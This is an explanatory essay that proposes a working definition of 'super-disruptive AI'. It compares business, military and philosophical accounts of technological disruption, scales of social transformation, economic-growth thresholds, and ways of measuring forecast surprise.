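# Super-disruptive AI: how to define it, how it could come about and why it is hard to forecast

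## What "disruptive" means when said of a technology

Super-disruptive AI is an advance in artificial intelligence (AI), or an accumulation of advances, that changes most areas of social life and whose kind, size, timing or consequences informed forecasters did not expect. The phrase has no settled meaning in the literature, so this is a working definition. It excludes a new AI system that bankrupts the makers of translation software, because the change is too narrow, and a vast change that arrives when and how most experts had forecast, because it is not a surprise.

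The word "disruptive" has two established meanings that conflict. One comes from a business school and concerns how successful firms lose their markets. The other comes from a committee that advised the US military on technological surprise. This conflict needs attention before the question of how large a disruption is. On that question, philosophers have proposed criteria for the size of a social disruption, and researchers have sorted transformative AI (AI that could bring practically irreversible change to most important aspects of life and society) into levels.

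### Christensen's theory and the small disk drive

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, wanted to explain why leading firms in computers, retail and steel kept losing their lead even though analysts and the business press admired their management. The usual explanations were technical complexity, poor judgment by managers and the inertia of large organisations. Christensen looked for a different one by studying the makers of disk drives, the devices on which computers store data. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) describes a pattern he found across several generations of drives. Established makers usually brought a new drive to market and kept their position when it was better at things customers already valued, such as how much data it held. But newcomers led, and the established makers languished or failed, when a new drive was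 small, light and rugged but no better on those measures.

In rough outline, disruption begins when engineers improve disk drives faster than customers' needs grow. The established makers end up selling more performance than many buyers can use, which leaves an opening at the bottom of the market. A newcomer then brings out a small drive that is worse by the accepted measures and of no use to the big makers' best customers. Some buyers at the fringe want it anyway because it is cheaper or more convenient. The established makers see low margins, a small market and nothing to offer their existing customers, so they spend their money elsewhere. The newcomer has few customers to please and few competing projects, so it takes the business.

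According to *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), a history of the trade in the *Business History Review*, the performance of the small drives then rose so quickly that the new firms took over the established markets too. They drove out most of the integrated companies that had founded the industry.

A competent, established maker can see the small drive coming and still decline to build it, for reasons that look financially sound. Christensen used "sustaining" for innovations that improve a product in ways its main customers already value. He reserved "disruptive" for the rarer kind that starts out inferior and challenges established products from the edge of the market.

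Later research revised the theory in a few ways. Some newcomers had entered at the bottom of an existing market, as discount retailers did. Others had sold to people who had not bought such a product before, as Sony did with its transistor pocket radio, which Christensen and colleagues call "new-market" disruption. A few established firms survived by setting up a separate unit and leaving it free to pursue the new business. The most consequential revision made disruption relative to a firm. Under this revision, anyone who calls an innovation disruptive needs to say which firm it disrupts. The internet, for example, was a sustaining innovation for mail-order retailers, who could use it to make more money in the way they already did, but a disruptive one for shops that could not use it to cut their costs.

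Most writers do not say which meaning they intend. Christensen and colleagues found 66,773 general-interest articles from 1993 to 2016 that used the theory's terms, compared with 133 academic articles in management. They complained that popular writers apply "disruption" to any new threat or large change. They had an interest in protecting their theory, but the complaint is fair, and readers can seldom tell from a headline about "disruptive AI" which meaning the writer had in mind.

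### Changes that no market theory covers

The theory explains disruption in terms of firms, customers, profit margins and competing products, so it does not apply where these are absent. A parliament has no low-margin segment for a newcomer to capture, and families have no incumbent supplier of child-rearing in the relevant sense. Market share is also a poor description of what happens when scientists change what they accept as evidence.

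*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a possible change of this wider sort. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part in them. As AI systems improve by small steps and replace people in work, decision-making, art and companionship, that need shrinks, and voting and consumer choice lose some of their influence. These pressures also reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers gain the means to influence policy and public opinion in favour of more replacement. The argument is about what could happen, and several of its steps are open to doubt. Christensen's theory could describe only the part of such a change in which one product displaces another.

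The market theory also includes cases that are far too small. Christensen and colleagues give the chotuKool, a battery-powered portable refrigerator, as one example of new-market disruption.

### Disruption as surprise

The second meaning has a military origin. The Pentagon's research directorate and the Defense Intelligence Agency's warning office asked the National Research Council, a US advisory body, how to build a system to forecast disruptive technologies 10 to 20 years ahead. The resulting report, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), defines a disruptive technology as "an innovative technology that triggers sudden and unexpected effects". Those effects can be on a national economy, security or quality of life, not only markets.

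It also makes disruptiveness depend partly on what experts expected. The National Research Council committee wrote that a technology is often disruptive because hardly any expert foresaw when it would mature, or because experts badly misjudged its impact or applications. GPS is an example of misjudged applications. The Department of Defense built it to meet military requirements, but civilians took it up before it was fully operational and went on to use it to track lost pets, find Alzheimer's patients, manage fleets of trucks and hunt for hidden treasure as a game.

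The National Research Council committee sorted disruptive technologies into two classes. Some displace an older technology, as the car displaced the horse and buggy. Others create a market or capability where none existed, and the committee's example is the personal computer. A familiar technology can become disruptive in either way when its price falls far enough or when somebody combines it with another. The intercontinental missile, for example, combined a rocket motor, a warhead and a guidance system, and the committee credited the guidance system with making the weapon disruptive.

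Both definitions cover the personal computer, since Christensen and colleagues count its early market as a new-market disruption. They differ on the jet engine, which the committee lists among technologies that make an older one obsolete by being superior. In Christensen's scheme, a product that is better from the start on the measures its main customers already care about is a sustaining innovation, the opposite of a disruptive one.

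The committee's definition doesn't set a minimum size either. Its other example of displacement is the DVD, which went from being used one-ninth as much as VHS tapes to nine times as much in less than five years. The definition therefore puts a change in how people watched films at home in the same class as the arrival of the car. Since neither definition includes a requirement about scale, "super" has to add one.

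### The personal computer, and the trouble with "sudden"

In the committee's history of the personal computer, the microcomputer was invented in 1970 but became cheap enough, and took a shape that consumers and businesses would accept, only later that decade. Commodore, Tandy and Apple brought it to market. The committee says many sages of the day then called it a passing fad, but it named none of them, so this is thin evidence of what informed people expected. VisiCalc, the first important spreadsheet program, then gave people a reason to buy the machine. IBM chose an open architecture, meaning that other manufacturers could make compatible parts and software without buying a licence, and Taiwanese producers used this to turn the computer into an affordable commodity. Word processors, e-mail and the web browser followed. Eventually typewriters became obsolete, and people learned, communicated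 and did business differently.

As the committee noted, a technology may exist for many years before it disrupts anything. The committee's other example is the internet, which took almost three decades to go from a Defense Department network to commercial use and broad deployment.

This is hard to square with the committee's own definition. The committee defined disruption by sudden effects, but then wrote that adoption need not be quick and that many disruptions involved no rapid adoption. It reconciled the two by looking at the shape of the adoption curve. A disruptive technology may have a long history, but its adoption curve bends sharply at some point, often because one group adopts it well before everyone else, as college students did with Facebook.

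That answer works for adoption, but the definition is about effects, and in the committee's own account the personal computer's effects were unnoticeable at first and then built up "progressively and eventually". The effects may have seemed sudden to people who had not been watching, but in that sense "sudden" describes the observers' expectations, which "unexpected" already covers. The working definition of super-disruptive AI therefore requires effects to be unexpected but not sudden. A change that takes twenty years can qualify if informed people misjudged where it was heading.

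Past failures also support judging a technology by its effects. Enthusiasts said the Segway scooter would transform personal mobility, but consumers did not adopt it for everyday travel. Cold fusion received wide publicity in the press before scientists showed that it did not work. A forecaster who judged by the excitement would have called both disruptive.

### General-purpose technologies

Electricity has thousands of uses, unlike a spreadsheet program, which has one main job. Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if most sectors can use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives electricity and the internet as examples of such technologies and calls both transformative but also "normal". It argues for seeing AI the same way,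 rather than as something like a separate and potentially superintelligent species. Even a reader who rejects that view of AI can accept from these examples that a technology can remake a society while remaining a tool that people build, buy and install.

The blog Jabberwocking has used "super-disruptive" in a similar sense, though not about AI, for discoveries so large that they make a surge of ordinarily disruptive discoveries possible for many years. The same post says that a single disruptive discovery may be built from many small pieces, and that the papers and patents behind the gene-editing technique CRISPR may each have been unremarkable. This is one reason for a definition to include accumulated advances as well as single leaps.

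General-purpose technologies are also unusually hard to forecast, because much of their effect depends on what other people later invent and reorganise around them. Someone who knew how well an electric motor ran could not have predicted from that alone what factories, kitchens and cities would look like once they had electricity.

### Capability, use and social effect

It helps to separate capability, use and social effect, which talk of "AI progress" tends to merge. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. Use is how widely firms, households and institutions have adopted it, and the spread of use is called diffusion. Social effect is the resulting change in how people work, govern themselves, learn and live together. The three came at different times for the personal computer. A working machine existed in 1970, buyers came some years later, and offices changed later still, once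 there was software worth running.

Suppose that an AI system reviews contracts as accurately as a good junior lawyer. This is a capability, and a short test can establish it. Use means how many law firms rely on the system, say, a year later, which depends on price, insurance, professional rules and whether the partners trust it. The social effects might be that firms stop hiring juniors, or that small traders who could never afford a lawyer begin to enforce their contracts. A forecaster could predict the test result correctly and still be badly wrong about junior hiring. Social effects can even come before use, because students who expect the system to arrive may choose another career before any firm has bought it.

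Discussions of how to forecast disruptive AI often use three terms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Its results are evidence about capability, and only indirectly about use or effect. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. For example, someone who groups AI with the personal computer and the internet will begin by expecting many years between invention and social effect. A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

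## How large a change in society must be

The working definition of super-disruptive AI requires change in "most areas of social life", so applying it requires a way to measure social change. Researchers have proposed scales based on how many parts of society a technology reaches, how deeply it alters what people believe and do, whether anybody could undo the change, or how fast the economy grows afterwards. These scales mostly give similar results for trivial changes, but different results for the printing press and AI.

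### One market or many

The simplest scale has two levels and comes from Schuelke-Leech (2018), *A model for understanding the orders of magnitude of disruptive technologies*. A first-order disruption stays within one market or industry, which is roughly what Christensen means by "disruption". A second-order disruption affects many industries and substantially changes norms, institutions, relationships and public policy.

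*What are socially disruptive technologies?* (Hopster, 2021) lists the four features by which Schuelke-Leech recognises a second-order technology. It grows out of fundamental technologies, often several in combination, and its development is not confined to one place. Different industries can apply it widely. It reorganises social norms, institutions and production beyond any single market. Finally, a single such technology does not drive growth across the whole economy, though several together may produce a Kondratieff long wave, a long period of rapid growth that follows a cluster of inventions.

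Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher of technology, illustrates the two orders with exoskeletons and blockchain. Exoskeletons, frames that strengthen a soldier's body, could change how armies organise their operations but have few obvious uses elsewhere. Blockchain, a way of keeping shared digital records, could affect finance, government administration and industrial production, so he thinks it has second-order potential. His judgment is about where people might apply blockchain, and a technology may end up changing only a few of the industries that could use it.

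Two steps are also too few to define super-disruptive AI, because a technology that changes norms in four industries lands on the same step as one that changes nearly everything. The novelty of the engineering can't be used to refine the scale, because it is a poor guide to how much society changes. Hopster takes two examples from earlier research by Carlsen and colleagues. Airliners changed society a great deal, even though their capacity, speed and cost improved gradually, with no radical change in how manufacturers built them. Anti-lock brakes involved a radical technical change for the car industry in the 1970s but had little effect on drivers' lives.

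### Hopster's seven criteria

Hopster's scale has seven criteria: depth, range, valence, ethical salience, uncertainty, pace and reversibility. On this scale, a technology can count as socially disruptive without meeting all seven, but it is more disruptive the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. Hopster calls depth a core criterion and reversibility arguably a subsidiary one, and leaves open how much weight the others carry.

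Depth is how far a technology affects deeply held beliefs, values, norms and basic human capacities. The mechanical ventilator, for example, put pressure on the distinction between being dead and being alive. Hopster thinks AI does something similar to agency, responsibility, intelligence and reasoning, which people long believed to be uniquely human. For contrast he uses the floppy disk. It disrupted an industry and its customers, but it overturned no basic social practice, challenged no fundamental concept and left political structures alone. (Hopster presents the floppy disk as Christensen's favourite example, although Christensen's early research was on rigid disk drives. The contrast works equally well with either.)

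Range is the number of domains a technology affects. Hopster borrows Schuelke-Leech's distinction and turns it into a matter of degree, so a technology is more disruptive the more domains it affects.

Valence concerns how strongly people feel about what changes. An artificial womb could upset family structures and gender roles, and many people would think this either very good or very bad. Hopster says better batteries would provoke no such feelings, even though batteries are everywhere. But this contrast depends on whom one asks, because he also notes in the same paper that advanced battery storage could relieve power shortages in the Global South, and a family that has lived with those shortages might feel strongly about a battery.

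Hopster calls a technology ethically salient if it creates moral dilemmas or confusion that existing ethics handles badly. Genome editing has provoked heated debate over human enhancement, and the mass analysis of personal data raises privacy questions that challenge current law. Single-serve coffee capsules disrupted the coffee market in the 1990s and raised some ethical issues about jobs and plastic waste, but the ease of making coffee does little to determine the quality of a society. Hopster suggests using the amount of ethical reflection a technology invites as an indicator. This is risky because philosophers write about what catches their attention, and he concedes in another context that foresight studies may hype some technologies and overlook others.

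Uncertainty includes both the difficulty of predicting what a technology will do once it combines with other technologies and social trends, and the confusion that follows when people no longer agree on what a concept means or what is right. These are distinct because observers could forecast a change perfectly and still be morally confused when it arrived.

Hopster considers a technology more disruptive the faster it changes society (pace) and the harder its effects are to undo (reversibility). His example of a technology with lasting effects is solar radiation management, which could alter the planet's environment in ways that people could not easily reverse and that might redirect human civilisation for centuries.

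Only three of the seven criteria, depth, range and reversibility, describe how much has changed. Valence and ethical salience describe how people react to the change, and pace and predictability describe how it arrives, so adding up all seven would be a poor measure of size. A slow, dull change to the way courts weigh evidence might score low on valence, ethical salience and pace and still be enormous. The criteria also overlap. Hopster says that people will typically find irreversible changes more ethically salient, so a plain sum would count permanence twice.

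### Transformation and disruption

Many writers use "transformation" and "disruption" for the same events, but Hopster separates them. A transformation alters the foundations of a society, and its distinguishing feature is that it is hard to undo. A disruption is more likely to come quickly and without warning, and it causes rupture and uncertainty. He describes it as a kind of change "in which the form is not yet settled".

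The Covid-19 pandemic, which Hopster calls the most prominent socially disruptive event of the recent past, shows how much rupture and permanence can differ. Governments closed schools, offices and borders within weeks, and hardly any family had planned for it. Most of those measures later ended, though some changes stayed, such as the habit of meeting by video. The change was therefore huge when measured by rupture but much smaller when measured by permanence. In many countries, migration from farms to cities caused less rupture but was more permanent. It took generations and people could watch it happening, but no government could now reverse it.

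The case for requiring speed is weaker than for the rest of the contrast, because researchers who use "disruption" as a technical term disagree about whether it must be fast. Hopster cites a typology by Suarez and Oliva of changes in organisations' environments, in which disruptive change is rare and intense but develops gradually. This is another reason to leave speed out of the working definition.

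Both words also mean something different from dependence. Many social practices in modern cities would be impossible without wastewater treatment, but Hopster calls it a socially sustaining technology because it has changed little over the last century and keeps an existing way of life going. Green energy is harder to place. It lets people keep their energy-intensive habits, but it also upsets the practice, as old as the industrial revolution, of getting energy from sources that run out. He concludes that an observer has to say which settled state of affairs a technology disturbs. A large effect on society does not make a technology disruptive if the effect is to keep things as they are.

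### Losing the ability to act together

A newer account, given by Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, focuses on how disruption affects people's ability to cope. They wanted a definition that picks out the technologies that need ethical scrutiny because they are disruptive, and not only because they are dangerous or unfair. On their account, socially disruptive technologies strain two capacities that people need. One is the ability to orient themselves by norms, that is, to know what others may expect of them, and the other is the ability to coordinate joint action.

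Deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of real people, are one of their examples. Suppose voters can no longer tell whether a recording of a minister is genuine. They have lost a general way to settle arguments about what politicians said, which was to play the recording. An earlier chapter, *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, included "normative disorientation" in its description of social disruption, alongside the idea that important aspects of society can no longer continue as before.

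In *Is Pornography a Socially Disruptive Technology?* (4TU.Ethics and Technology, 2026), Suzanne Kappé, a doctoral researcher at TU Delft, applies the 2026 account to two cases. One is the contraceptive pill, which made pregnancy after sex less likely and so helped make sex before marriage socially acceptable. She says societies often go through a period in which nobody knows how to regulate the new behaviour before new norms replace the old ones.

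Pornography is a harder case because it may have strengthened the existing order. Its feminist critics in the 1980s and 1990s argued that it reinforced the subordination of women. Kappé still counts it as disruptive. The critics said that filmed pornography did more than express an opinion and trained men to link desire with violence. Their opponents defended it as free speech. The two sides were then disputing the scope of free speech, one of the rules people relied on to settle such disputes.

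In this more practical sense of depth, a technology goes deep when it damages the means by which people resolve the conflicts it causes. Hopster's 2021 paper left open whether disruption is good or bad, but Anderson and colleagues hold that the burden of disorientation counts against a disruptive technology in itself, even if the technology later contributes to moral progress. They also note that some groups have more resources than others for coping with that burden.

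*Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating technology as part of the environment that humans build for themselves. Disruptions to that environment happen at different scales of space and time, and people who lack the means to adapt are harmed more. Average disruption across a country could therefore be low even if people in some towns or professions were completely disoriented.

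However, disorientation has no natural unit. A new tool may bewilder the members of a small profession as much as the collapse of the courts bewilders a whole country. The account describes what sort of damage to look for, but we still need a measure of range to judge its scale.

### Three levels of transformative AI

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) built a scale specifically for AI, beginning with irreversibility. They call a change practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Electricity qualifies because so much now depends on it that removing it would disrupt healthcare and trade and very likely cause a catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons qualify because they permanently changed what great powers must consider before fighting each other.

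Irreversible changes then differ in breadth, meaning how many aspects of life they affect, and in extremity, meaning how large they are relative to their period. From these Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone derive three levels:

- **Narrowly transformative AI** could bring practically irreversible change mainly within one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical parallel is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
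- **Transformative AI** could bring such change to most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A pervasive rise in economic productivity would be a key indicator.
- **Radically transformative AI** could do all this and also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that people had thought practically irreversible. The parallels are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

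Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology has caused a change at the highest level. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so in combination with other social factors. AI may be unusual because it is less a single technology than a method that produces many, such as systems for language, vision and robotics. This is another reason to let a definition of super-disruptive AI cover accumulated advances.

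All three levels refer to potential, because nobody can be certain in advance what a type of AI system will do to society. In their view, for example, governments with enough money could already use AI surveillance widely, and it might permanently strengthen authoritarian states against dissent, but whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology. However, a claim about potential is very hard to refute. If a system changes nothing for thirty years, its defenders can say that the potential is still there. Super-disruptive AI, by contrast, is AI that does change society, so a forecaster can only give a probability in advance that an advance in AI will turn out to be super-disruptive.

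Requiring a change to be permanent can let in minor changes and exclude serious ones. Manufacturers have used the QWERTY keyboard since the 1870s, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite it as a layout that people now commonly think inferior but are very unlikely to abandon, so a change can be locked in without mattering much. They leave racial and gender bias in AI systems out of their framework because societies have made progress on such biases over the past century, which suggests that the harm is reversible. But a reversible injustice can still last for a person's whole working life.

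For practical reasons, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also treat breadth and extremity as rising together across the levels, so a change that is narrow but extreme has no obvious place. They concede that critics might expect far wider effects than the lowest level suggests if, for instance, AI weapons led to an unprecedented war between great powers or AI surveillance led to very durable authoritarian rule.

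### Economic growth as the yardstick

Holden Karnofsky set a higher bar in 2016, when he was deciding which AI risks his grantmaking organisation should work on. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he considered the most important developments in history. His "transformative" therefore corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative", and readers can easily confuse the two terms.

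Karnofsky admitted that the comparison leaves a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition that an AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is to do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is to be able to perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The third is to be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

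The wage test is fairly concrete, and fixing the tasks as of 2016 keeps the standard the same as jobs change. But it tests capability, so an AI could pass it when hardly any employers had bought it and society had changed little. Karnofsky says neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks an AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, later reported that most people who came across the comparison with the industrial revolution thought it meant a much smaller change, so it published a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the change that followed any other event, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. A definition that requires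 change on that scale therefore excludes events like the Black Death and the world wars, even though they upended the societies of people who lived through them.

A forecaster who wants more precision than a historical comparison offers can set a threshold for the growth of world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. If output grows by a share *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. This takes about 23 years at 3 per cent, which is close to the pace of recent decades, and less than three years at 30 per cent. Over 23 years, output would about double at 3 per cent growth but increase more than four-hundredfold at 30 per cent.

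A numerical threshold like this lets people who disagree on other questions agree on whether the world has reached it. But it doesn't show that AI was the cause, and it omits a lot. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise research by Coyle and Poquiz on what the standard output statistics miss, including free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. If a free AI system replaced paid legal advice, for example, measured output might fall at first, although more people would be getting advice.

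The growth figure also leaves out how income is distributed. In a model by Restrepo that Agrawal and colleagues describe, workers' share of income approaches zero even though people still have some economic role. Output in such an economy could pass any threshold while most families lost their main source of income and influence. Growth is only one of the nine challenges for economists in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal. The others include decision-making power, flows of information and human well-being.

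Output can also grow quickly without much change in society. An oil discovery may raise a small country's output by a third in a year and leave its courts, schools and families much as they were. Researchers also disagree about whether to expect growth at all. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat a pervasive rise in productivity as a key indicator of transformative AI, whereas Schuelke-Leech holds that a second-order technology does not drive growth across the economy by itself. If she is right, an observer who relies on growth figures could overlook a technology that has already changed norms and institutions in many industries.

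### Scoring the printing press, the floppy disk and present AI

To illustrate the disagreements, suppose an observer scores each technology from 0 to 3 on depth, range and permanence, where 0 means no noticeable change and 3 means as much change as any single technology has caused. The scores below are illustrative judgments, and other observers might change several by a point.

Hopster lists the printing press among the technologies that fit his criteria to a substantial degree, and credits it with opening a new era in how humans think. Printed books and pamphlets changed religion, science, schooling and politics. The change no longer depends on the press, since mass literacy would survive on screens if every press vanished.

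The floppy disk scores 0 for depth, for the reasons Hopster gives. It scores 1 for range because its effects stayed mostly within computing. It also scores 1 for permanence because other kinds of storage replaced it, but people kept the habit of carrying files from one machine to another.

Present AI systems are harder to score. They challenge concepts such as agency and creativity, but people have not settled on replacements, which suggests 2 for depth. For range, Agrawal and colleagues describe AI agents that can assist or replace people across many professional domains. This is a claim about capability, so an observer who counts potential effects might give 3 and one who counts only actual effects might give 2. Permanence can't be scored on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test, because the test applies to changes that have already occurred and this one is still under way, so its score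 could be anywhere from 0 to 3.

| | Depth | Range | Permanence | Total with equal weights (out of 9) | Total with depth × 3, range × 2, permanence × 1 (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Floppy disk | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Present AI | 2 | 2–3 | 0–3 | 4–8 | 10–15 |

The second set of weights follows Hopster's remark that depth is a core criterion and reversibility a lesser one. If a technology needs half of the available points to count as a large disruption, AI's lowest total with equal weights, 4 out of 9, falls just short, so the verdict depends on how permanent the changes prove to be. With the second set, its lowest total is 10 out of 18, so AI passes whatever happens later, even though the evidence about AI is the same in both columns.

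Other criteria change the ranking further. The printing press ranks low on Open Philanthropy's six measures, since nothing before the industrial revolution changed them by a comparable amount. Its effects may also have been too slow to qualify. Gutenberg printed his Bible in the 1450s, and Luther began his quarrel with the Church some sixty years later. A printer who worked through the first of those decades might reasonably have thought the press useful without noticing any upheaval in society.

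### Is any cut-off arbitrary?

The line at half the points is arbitrary, and one at 45 or 55 per cent would be just as good. But as with many vague boundaries, its exact position doesn't affect the clear cases. The floppy disk scores no more than 1 out of 3 on anything, so it can't get more than a third of the points, whatever the weights. The printing press always gets all of them. A line anywhere between a third and the maximum therefore separates the two.

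The objection has more force for AI, because the verdict depends on choices that the evidence can't settle. The weights depend on what the observer thinks matters in a society. Someone who cares most about livelihoods will weigh the evidence differently from someone who cares most about the concepts people live by. The observer can address this by stating the line and the weights before looking at the case, and then checking whether other reasonable choices give the same verdict. If they don't, the observer should say that the case is borderline.

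The phrase "most areas of social life" can be made workable in the same way. An observer might name a society and list eight areas in advance, for example work, family, education, government, law, security, science and culture. An area counts as changed if an important norm, institution or practice in it has broken down or given way to a different one for people in general, not just within one trade. "Most" then means at least five of the eight. Someone else might merge law with government or split culture in two, and repeating the count with such a list would show whether the answer depends on how the areas are divided.

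The changes counted need not be permanent. If AI threw five areas into disorder and people took three years to restore them, society would still have functioned differently during that time, much as it did during the pandemic. Such a change could be super-disruptive without being transformative in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense. If AI permanently altered all eight areas as most informed forecasters had predicted, the change would be transformative but not super-disruptive.

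## What makes a change unexpected

Whether a change is unexpected depends on somebody's forecast of it. Anyone who calls a change unexpected has to say who failed to expect it, when, and what they got wrong. Otherwise, one person can call an event obvious and another can call it astonishing even if they agree on all the facts.

Hardly anyone expected the Iranian revolution of 1979. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) writes that, right up to the revolution, the KGB thought the Shah would survive the unrest, and that his fall surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the opposition from exile. The decline of the Soviet Union surprised some people much more than others. Many US officials felt that nobody had warned them, but Bruce Berkowitz writes in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse* that the record shows intelligence analysts had detected the slowdown in the Soviet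 economy and served officials about as well as anyone could reasonably expect.

The date of a forecast matters because most changes become expected shortly before they happen. East and West Germany signed a treaty of unification in August 1990 and united that October, so anybody asked in September would have expected it. The useful forecasts are made while people still have time to prepare, which may mean years ahead for a school system and hours ahead for a stock trader.

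### Kind, size, timing and consequences

A forecaster can be wrong about what kind of change is coming, how large it will be, when it will arrive or what it will lead to.

The discovery of X-rays was unexpected because physicists had never considered that rays might pass through flesh, not because they had judged it unlikely. Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with cathode rays in 1895 when he noticed a glowing screen that should have stayed dark. Within months, doctors were using X-rays to look at broken bones.

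The stock market crash of October 1987 surprised investors by its size. They knew share prices could fall, but the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 per cent in one day, compared with about 13 per cent on the worst day of the 1929 crash.

German reunification was surprising mainly for its timing, since West Germans had discussed it for forty years. Pollsters repeatedly asked them whether they expected a united Germany "in the foreseeable future". *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives the share who answered "absolutely" or "probably" as 43 per cent in 1953, 7 per cent in 1983 and 23 per cent in 1989. In 1989 the largest group, 44 per cent, was unsure. These shares don't measure how probable any one respondent thought reunification was.

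Chlorofluorocarbons had unexpected consequences. Chemists developed them around 1930 as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators, and manufacturers adopted them much as intended. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer.

### Measuring surprise

If a forecaster gave an event probability *p* and the event happened, its surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. A fair coin that lands heads gives 1 bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another. An event with a probability of 10 per cent gives 3.3 bits, and one with a probability of 2 per cent gives 5.6. The surprise is 0 bits if the forecaster gave the event a probability of 1, and infinite if the forecaster gave it a probability of 0, which is a good reason to avoid forecasts of 0. Because the measure is logarithmic, the surprises of independent events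 add up, so two fair coins that both land heads give 2 bits.

A large number of bits of surprise does not prove that the forecast was bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* discusses a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. Whichever ticket wins, the result carries about 20 bits, yet everybody knew that some ticket would win. We can allow for this by comparing the surprise with the amount the forecaster expected, which is found by multiplying the surprise of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For the lottery, the expected surprise is also about 20 bits, so the result gives no reason to doubt the forecast. But someone who assigns probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent to two outcomes expects only about 0.5 bits. If the unlikely outcome happens, the surprise is 3.3 bits, which is some evidence of a misjudgment.

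Bits work less well for timing, because the probability of any exact date is tiny. A better measure is where the actual date falls in the forecaster's distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance that AI systems will teach most school lessons in some country by 2032, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2060. If it happens in 2041, the date is close to the middle of the distribution, so the timing is not surprising. If it happens in 2031, the date falls in the earliest tenth. If it still has not happened in 2061, the forecaster should be surprised by the delay, because they gave only a 10 per cent chance that it would happen after 2060 or never.

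### Whose forecast counts

In an invented case, three groups estimate the probability that, within three years, most people in a certain country will take their civil disputes to an AI arbitrator instead of a court. Staff at the laboratory building the arbitrator say 60 per cent, outside experts say 10 per cent and the public says 2 per cent. The shift happens just before the three years are up. An observer had decided beforehand to call anything above 3 bits unexpected, meaning anything with a probability below 12.5 per cent.

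| Group | Probability given | Surprise in bits | Unexpected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | 60% | 0.7 | No |
| Outside experts | 10% | 3.3 | Yes |
| Public | 2% | 5.6 | Yes |

If the experts had given the change a 15 per cent chance, their surprise would have been 2.7 bits and the change would have counted as unexpected for them. Averaging the three groups' estimates gives 24 per cent, or about 2 bits, which classes the change as expected even though two of the three groups did not expect it.

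There are reasons for and against using each group. The laboratory staff knew most about the system, but they may have been unable to publish what they knew, and a forecast that others can't see doesn't help them prepare. Governments can also keep such information secret. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) cites a Czechoslovak government bulletin on public opinion that warned poll-takers not to show it even to their friends. The public's low figure might reflect considered doubt, or it might reflect that most people had never thought about AI arbitrators.

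The working definition of super-disruptive AI refers to "informed forecasters", and the outside experts fit this best because they had studied the question and could share their reasons. By their forecast, the change was unexpected. An observer should still report all three figures, because a large gap between the laboratory's figure and the other two suggests that the missing information existed but did not reach the people who needed it.

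A group could also avoid this kind of surprise by giving every proposed change a high probability, so observers need to score forecasts of changes that didn't happen too. If the arbitrator had failed, the laboratory staff would have been the most surprised group, at 1.3 bits, compared with 0.2 for the experts.

### Black swans

In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) defines a black swan as an event with three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards invent explanations that make it look predictable. The name comes from the Europeans' belief that all swans are white, which a single black swan in Australia was enough to refute. Taleb's examples include the First World War, the end of the Soviet bloc, the spread of the internet and the 1987 crash. In a footnote to *The Black Swan*, he adds that the failure of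 a highly expected event to happen is also a black swan.

Taleb's first attribute is stricter than the working definition of super-disruptive AI. An event to which most experts gave a 5 per cent probability would count as unexpected under a 3-bit threshold, but the experts evidently had some reason to think it possible. Unlike the working definition, Taleb's does not require an event to change most areas of social life.

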